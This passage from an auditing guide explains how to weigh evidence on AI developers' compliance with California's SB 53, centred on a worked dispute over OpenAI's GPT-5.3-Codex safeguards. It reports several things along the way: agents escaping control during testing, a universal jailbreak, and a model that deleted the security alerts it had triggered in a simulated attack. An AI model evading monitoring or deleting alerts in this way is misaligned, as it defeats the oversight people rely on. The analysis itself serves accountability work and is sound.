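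Simple facts in official announcements, such as dates, also need checking. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which a local news site posted on 2 October, the California Department of Justice wrote that it had served OpenAI "yesterday". Some later news reports dated the subpoena to September and others to October. If the exact day matters, the auditor should get the subpoena or the original dated release.

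### Securities filings

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify its annual and quarterly reports, and investors can sue over materially false statements. A listed company must also generally disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. These filings can provide a dated account of an incident that the state AI laws don't cover.

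Statements about past events are the most useful to an auditor. A warning that a model "could" cause harm is weak evidence of whether it has, because companies list risks at length to protect themselves from lawsuits and may describe a problem as hypothetical after it has occurred.

### When a filing contradicts a public statement

According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. California also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing. To turn these allegations into evidence, an auditor would need the exact wording and date of OpenAI's public assurance, and the company's written answer to the state.

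The auditor would then compare four things:

- **Subject:** whether both statements concern the same tests and models
- **Period:** whether the losses of control happened before or after the assurance
- **Definition:** whether "lost control" includes minor events, such as a single unauthorised request
- **Knowledge:** what the company knew when it reassured the public

If the assurance dates from March and the company discovered the losses in July, the assurance may have been wrong without being dishonest. The auditor should ask the company to reconcile the two statements before reporting a contradiction. If it can't, the auditor can report that the public assurance was inaccurate, based on the company's admission to the state. The filing deserves more weight here mainly because it hurts the company. If a company files a reassuring report and its chief executive later admits to a serious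 failure in an interview, the interview may be the better evidence.

Some apparent contradictions disappear on closer reading. Anthropic's securities filing about its AI research threshold seemed to go further than the card for Mythos 5.2 because the filing relied on expectations about future models, whereas the card described current ones. Both could be accurate, and an auditor should cite them together.

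A filing that would settle a dispute may be secret. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The summaries of internal-use risk that OpenAI prepares for California might address those doubts, but the public can't compare them with the company's public statements.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

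*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, examines how California should implement SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the report on 10 November 2026. In the approach the title describes, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. According to the report, how well this works will depend on early choices, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents.

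If a company hasn't filed anything, the auditor first has to know whether the law covers it. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but California's SB 53 doesn't require such a list. A developer just below the computing threshold might have a very capable model and no duty to report anything.

Filings are hard to compare when their level of detail differs. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 sets no standards for the disclosures, so one developer could describe its tests in fifty pages and another in a few paragraphs, and both might comply. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while Illinois requires only a description of how the company approaches it, so a short framework could satisfy Illinois law but not New York's.

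Officials decide during triage how much to check each report. In New York and Illinois, they must review developers' incident reports and may review reports from the public, but neither state's law defines "review". An official could read a report and file it without requesting any logs. An auditor shouldn't describe a report as "verified by the state" without evidence of what the state did.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected more broadly that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation is an advocacy group, but events in 2026 largely support its point. California opened its investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and the state's new laws on auditors don't require developers to hire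 one. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, were more optimistic and described SB 53's measures as "evidence-generating", though much of the evidence goes only to officials.

*Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the filings. The report discloses these moves, and an auditor who cites it should too.

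### Whether incident reports should stay secret

Security is a good reason for confidentiality. A detailed account of how a model evaded monitoring could help someone repeat the evasion, and an incident report may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in another company's systems. Confidentiality may also encourage candour. If every report reached the press within days, lawyers would probably cut reports to the legal minimum, and engineers might hesitate to write down early suspicions.

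Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In a lawsuit against a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, xAI argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This argument against publication has much less force against a confidential filing to the state.

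When a filing is confidential, nobody outside government can compare it with the company's public statements unless the company agrees. Other developers can't learn from the details, and people affected by an incident may not know that a report exists. Officials may also struggle to get useful information. According to CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, California's complaint described OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

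The candour argument is stronger for details that a developer could leave out, such as staff members' early theories about the cause, than for facts it must report anyway. A state could therefore publish the developer's name, the date and the category of incident soon after the report is filed, and release the description once the affected companies have fixed the security holes.

Publishing descriptions without company names would be of limited use. Only a handful of models exceeded the laws' computing threshold in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), so readers could often guess the developer, though they might guess wrong.

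Until the states publish more, an auditor can ask a developer to release the dates and categories of its filings, along with the agencies' acknowledgements. This would let outsiders check whether the company met its deadlines without revealing how any attack worked.

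## From separate items to a finding

The items that pass the four tests often differ in weight, and some contradict each other. The auditor has to turn them into one conclusion for each criterion and show the steps so that a reader can dispute them.

### The evidence log and the four findings

An evidence log is a table with one row per item and six columns: the criterion or part of it, the item, its source, the tests it passed, the claim it supports, and what would overturn that claim. The last column requires the auditor to describe contrary evidence before the company produces any. An auditor who can't think of anything to write there may have recorded an opinion instead of evidence. Leads and rejected items go on a separate list.

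Each criterion then gets one of four findings:

- Met: the evidence supports every part of the criterion.
- Not met: the evidence shows that the company failed the criterion.
- Partly met: the company fulfilled some separate parts and failed others, and the report names them.
- Cannot be determined: the evidence leaves open something on which the result depends.

"Partly met" means that the developer did only part of what the criterion requires, not that the evidence is weak. If a developer promised outside tests for biology and cybersecurity and skipped biology, it partly met the criterion. If the auditor can't tell whether the biology test happened, the finding is "cannot be determined", with a note that the cybersecurity test did happen.

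### Counting independent sources

Suppose an auditor starts at even odds and finds three independent items that each favour a claim three to one. Each item multiplies the odds by three, so together they raise the odds to 27 to 1, which makes the claim about 96% likely to be true (27 ÷ 28).

Three articles that repeat one source count only once, so the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. In many cases, the articles are partly independent. If the second reporter also spoke to someone new, the auditor might multiply the odds by 1.5, which brings them to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

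An auditor can check whether two items are independent by asking whether one mistake could have produced both. Broadband Breakfast and KSL published the same Associated Press story about California's lawsuit against OpenAI, with a few verbs changed in KSL's version. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* is a separate article, but it quotes the same OpenAI spokesman, partly in the same words. All three pages get the lawsuit's allegations from one source, the state's complaint.

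These ratios are judgements, because nobody has collected thousands of claims by AI developers, established which were true, and counted how often each kind of evidence accompanied them. If each of the three items deserved a ratio of only 2 to 1, the result would be 8 to 1, or 89%. The starting odds are also a judgement. An auditor who started at 1 to 9 would reach only 75% with the same three items and ratios that gave 96% before.

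A report therefore shouldn't state that a claim is "96% likely". The arithmetic is useful for catching double counting and for checking whether a conclusion still holds with less favorable ratios.

### When items conflict

When two items seem to conflict, the auditor first checks whether they concern different versions, dates or definitions. If the conflict is real, the auditor traces each item to its origin instead of counting the sources on each side.

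For example, sources conflict on whether California served its subpoena on OpenAI in September or, as IBTimes UK reported, in October. The California Department of Justice announcement gives the date only as "yesterday", but its metadata shows that it was created at 10:49 p.m. on 30 September and last changed the next morning. "Yesterday" was therefore 29 or 30 September.

The announcement of the later lawsuit, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), helps choose between them. Its embedded creation date is Sunday 15 November, but the text says Rob Bonta filed the suit "today", and he filed it on Monday. The creation date probably records when staff drafted a page, not when they released it. If so, the state released the subpoena announcement on 1 October and had served the subpoena on 30 September.

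If a conflict remains, the auditor reports both items. In the earlier example, a fourth independent item that favoured the opposite conclusion three to one would reduce the odds from 27 to 1 to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But an unexplained conflict can also mean that one of the items is not what it seems, and multiplying the odds doesn't account for that.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

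The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, shows how the log works in a full case. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI lacked safeguards its own framework required, and that OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

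The rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025. A table lists capability thresholds, the risk associated with each, and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, these include:

- security controls
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment
- safeguards against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment"

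Misuse safeguards are meant to stop malicious users. Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model that itself acts against its developer's intentions.

Under this table, a public release triggers the misuse safeguards, while large-scale use inside OpenAI triggers the misalignment safeguards. The allegation is usually summarised as a complaint about the model's release, but large-scale internal use may have begun before 5 February. The auditor could therefore write this criterion: "Before large-scale internal deployment of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had safeguards against misalignment that met its High standard."

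This wording excludes some striking evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for an OpenAI model, a method that gets past the model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card. This evidence belongs under the criterion on misuse instead.

### Where the two readings part

The Midas Project interprets the misalignment safeguards as applying to any model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI interprets them as applying only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

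In the framework's table, the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the column that describes the risk, where OpenAI warns that such a model could bypass its sandboxes and monitoring. The safeguards column has no such condition.

OpenAI's reading has reasonable arguments behind it. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI chooses safeguards by first identifying how a harm could plausibly happen. If the harm needs autonomy and the model has none, there may be nothing to guard against. A second table calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category, but that instruction is in the row on long-range autonomy. If High capability alone triggered it, OpenAI would have needed such a report for its recent models rated High in biology.

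The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, and another part of the framework supports that reading. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it can make to show that a misaligned model is safe. This suggests that the company should make that argument in a safeguards report, which its internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews, rather than use it to justify skipping the report.

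The text seems to support the stricter reading somewhat better, but not enough to dismiss the other. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites two more commentators who agreed. Their arguments may help an auditor interpret the framework, but all three were reading the same public text, so they are not independent sources about what OpenAI did.

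### The completed log

| Part of the criterion | Item | Source | Tests passed | What it supports | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Framework, version 2 | OpenAI | All four | The exact wording of the safeguard and the risk | A different version in force when internal use began |
| High capability | System card, 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | All four | OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity | A correction from OpenAI |
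| Large-scale internal use | The card's description of monitoring "all internal Codex usage" | OpenAI | All four | Staff used the model; the scale is unknown | Records showing no internal use |
| Adequate safeguards | The card's statement that monitoring was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal use | OpenAI, against its own interest | All four | Monitoring alone fell short | A retraction with evidence that the monitoring could block harm |
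| Autonomy, under OpenAI's reading | A spokesperson's statement that the model did not demonstrate it | OpenAI, quoted by Nolan | All four, as evidence of OpenAI's position | OpenAI judged that the model lacked it | Minutes showing that the Safety Advisory Group disagreed |
| Autonomy, under OpenAI's reading | The card's results from simulated cyberattacks | OpenAI | All four | The model could complete long attacks in simulations | Logs showing that people guided it |

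The auditor used the Midas Project's allegation as a lead to decide which documents to compare, and those documents are now the evidence. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, so her article doesn't corroborate the allegation. She also paraphrases the card loosely, writing that OpenAI acknowledged that its measures "may not appear to meet the framework's required standard". OpenAI's admission was narrower and concerned its monitoring, which checked activity only after the fact and so could not prevent harm.

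Other items fail the tests. *California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case* (Moynihan, 2026) describes a complaint of 23 pages and 14 exhibits on the desk of Attorney General Maria Ramirez, but California's attorney general is Rob Bonta. The exact page count doesn't make the account reliable, and the auditor would need to find the complaint itself before using any of this.

Evidence about later models isn't relevant to a finding about GPT-5.3-Codex. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the Midas Project's founder told Fortune that the models involved seemed to have reached OpenAI's highest danger threshold. That doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. In September the group made new allegations about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI denied. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's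 reporting, these concerned risk ratings under a different framework that OpenAI had published in May. The group's allegations also don't corroborate each other, because they all come from the same source.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

The card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the newer model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered, and completed the task. American government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.

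But a scenario counted as a pass if the model succeeded in even one of 16 attempts, and the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target. The security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attacks using CyScenarioBench, and the model solved nothing. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench.

OpenAI's caution was uneven. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. For long-range autonomy, it relied instead on the lack of evidence that the model had the capability. OpenAI's definitions of the two abilities overlap heavily, though autonomy also requires working without human direction and, where needed, deceiving people. An auditor should ask OpenAI why it resolved the doubt differently in the two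 cases.

### The strongest finding the public record allows

No authority appears to have ruled on the allegation by December 2026. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit arose from the Hugging Face break-in, and its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. In the complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but this allegation is too general to settle what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

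An auditor with only public material could write:

The evidence does not settle whether OpenAI met the safeguards requirement for internal use. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and used it internally, and it acknowledged that its monitoring was not adequate for a safeguards report on that use. If High capability alone triggered the requirement, the evidence suggests that OpenAI failed to meet it, but does not establish that internal use was large-scale or that no other safeguards met the standard. If the requirement also depended on long-range autonomy, the finding depends on whether the model had that capability, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure.

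This finding doesn't confirm the Midas Project's allegation or support OpenAI's confidence that it complied. The auditor can be firmer on the narrower point that OpenAI relied on a condition its framework did not state next to the safeguard. OpenAI explained that condition in the card it published with the model, without first amending the framework.

The result could depend on who has the burden of proof. If the audit's rules required OpenAI to prove compliance, the company would have to show adequate safeguards under the first reading, or a lack of autonomy under the second. The public record shows neither convincingly, so the finding could be "not met" under both readings.

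Inside access could resolve much of this. Usage records would show how many employees had the model and when. The most useful document might be one, written before the dispute, in which OpenAI staff applied the rule to an actual or planned model.

### Correcting errors before publication

Before publishing, the auditor should send the company the factual passages about it and a list of the items of evidence behind them, with a fixed deadline, such as ten working days. The company can correct errors if it supplies evidence, but it can't rewrite the finding. If it doesn't reply by the deadline, publication goes ahead. Anyone else the report criticises should get the same chance to respond.

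If OpenAI produced records showing that only a small team had used GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have to change the log and probably the finding. If OpenAI replied only that the auditor had misread the framework, the auditor would print that disagreement alongside the finding.

Fortune's story shows how corrections can improve a report without removing the allegation. On the day of publication, the magazine moved OpenAI's statement about compliance higher and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. It also clarified why OpenAI had discussed the framework's wording in the card. A note at the end of the story lists all three changes. An auditor should publish a similar list, including any corrections the company requested and the auditor rejected. A review can also catch small mistakes, such as Fortune calling the Midas Project's founder Tyler Johnston in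 February and Tyler Johnson in July.

### When a finding expires

A finding about whether OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't expire, although new evidence may change it. But a finding that the safeguards on OpenAI's latest model were adequate would have been out of date within weeks, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, according to PPC Land.

The auditor should give every finding about current conditions an expiry date, perhaps 90 days after publication. The finding should lapse sooner if the company replaces the model, materially changes its safeguards or adopts a new framework. The auditor should then mark it as expired but leave it online, because readers may need to know what was true at the time.

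Some evidence is already old when a model comes out. Outside experts spent 3,526 hours attacking a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI gave them earlier models and changed the safeguard's configuration and the policies behind it. OpenAI thought a newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly. An auditor who uses those results should name the models tested and ask for the tests to be repeated on the released model.

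### Stating what the auditor did not see

A general disclaimer that the auditor "did not have access to all relevant information" is nearly useless. Readers need to know which documents were missing, whether the auditor asked for them, how the company replied, and which finding each one could change.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor working from public material would list:

- OpenAI's internal safeguards report, of which the card contains a public summary
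- records of who used the model inside the company, and from what date
- the results of the substitute tests for autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for its judgement
- drafts or internal guidance showing how OpenAI understood the rule before February 2026

The first two documents could show whether OpenAI met the criterion under the stricter reading. The third matters only under OpenAI's reading, and the fourth could help decide which reading to use. The auditor should note in the report any of these documents they never asked for, because readers might otherwise assume that OpenAI had refused to provide them.
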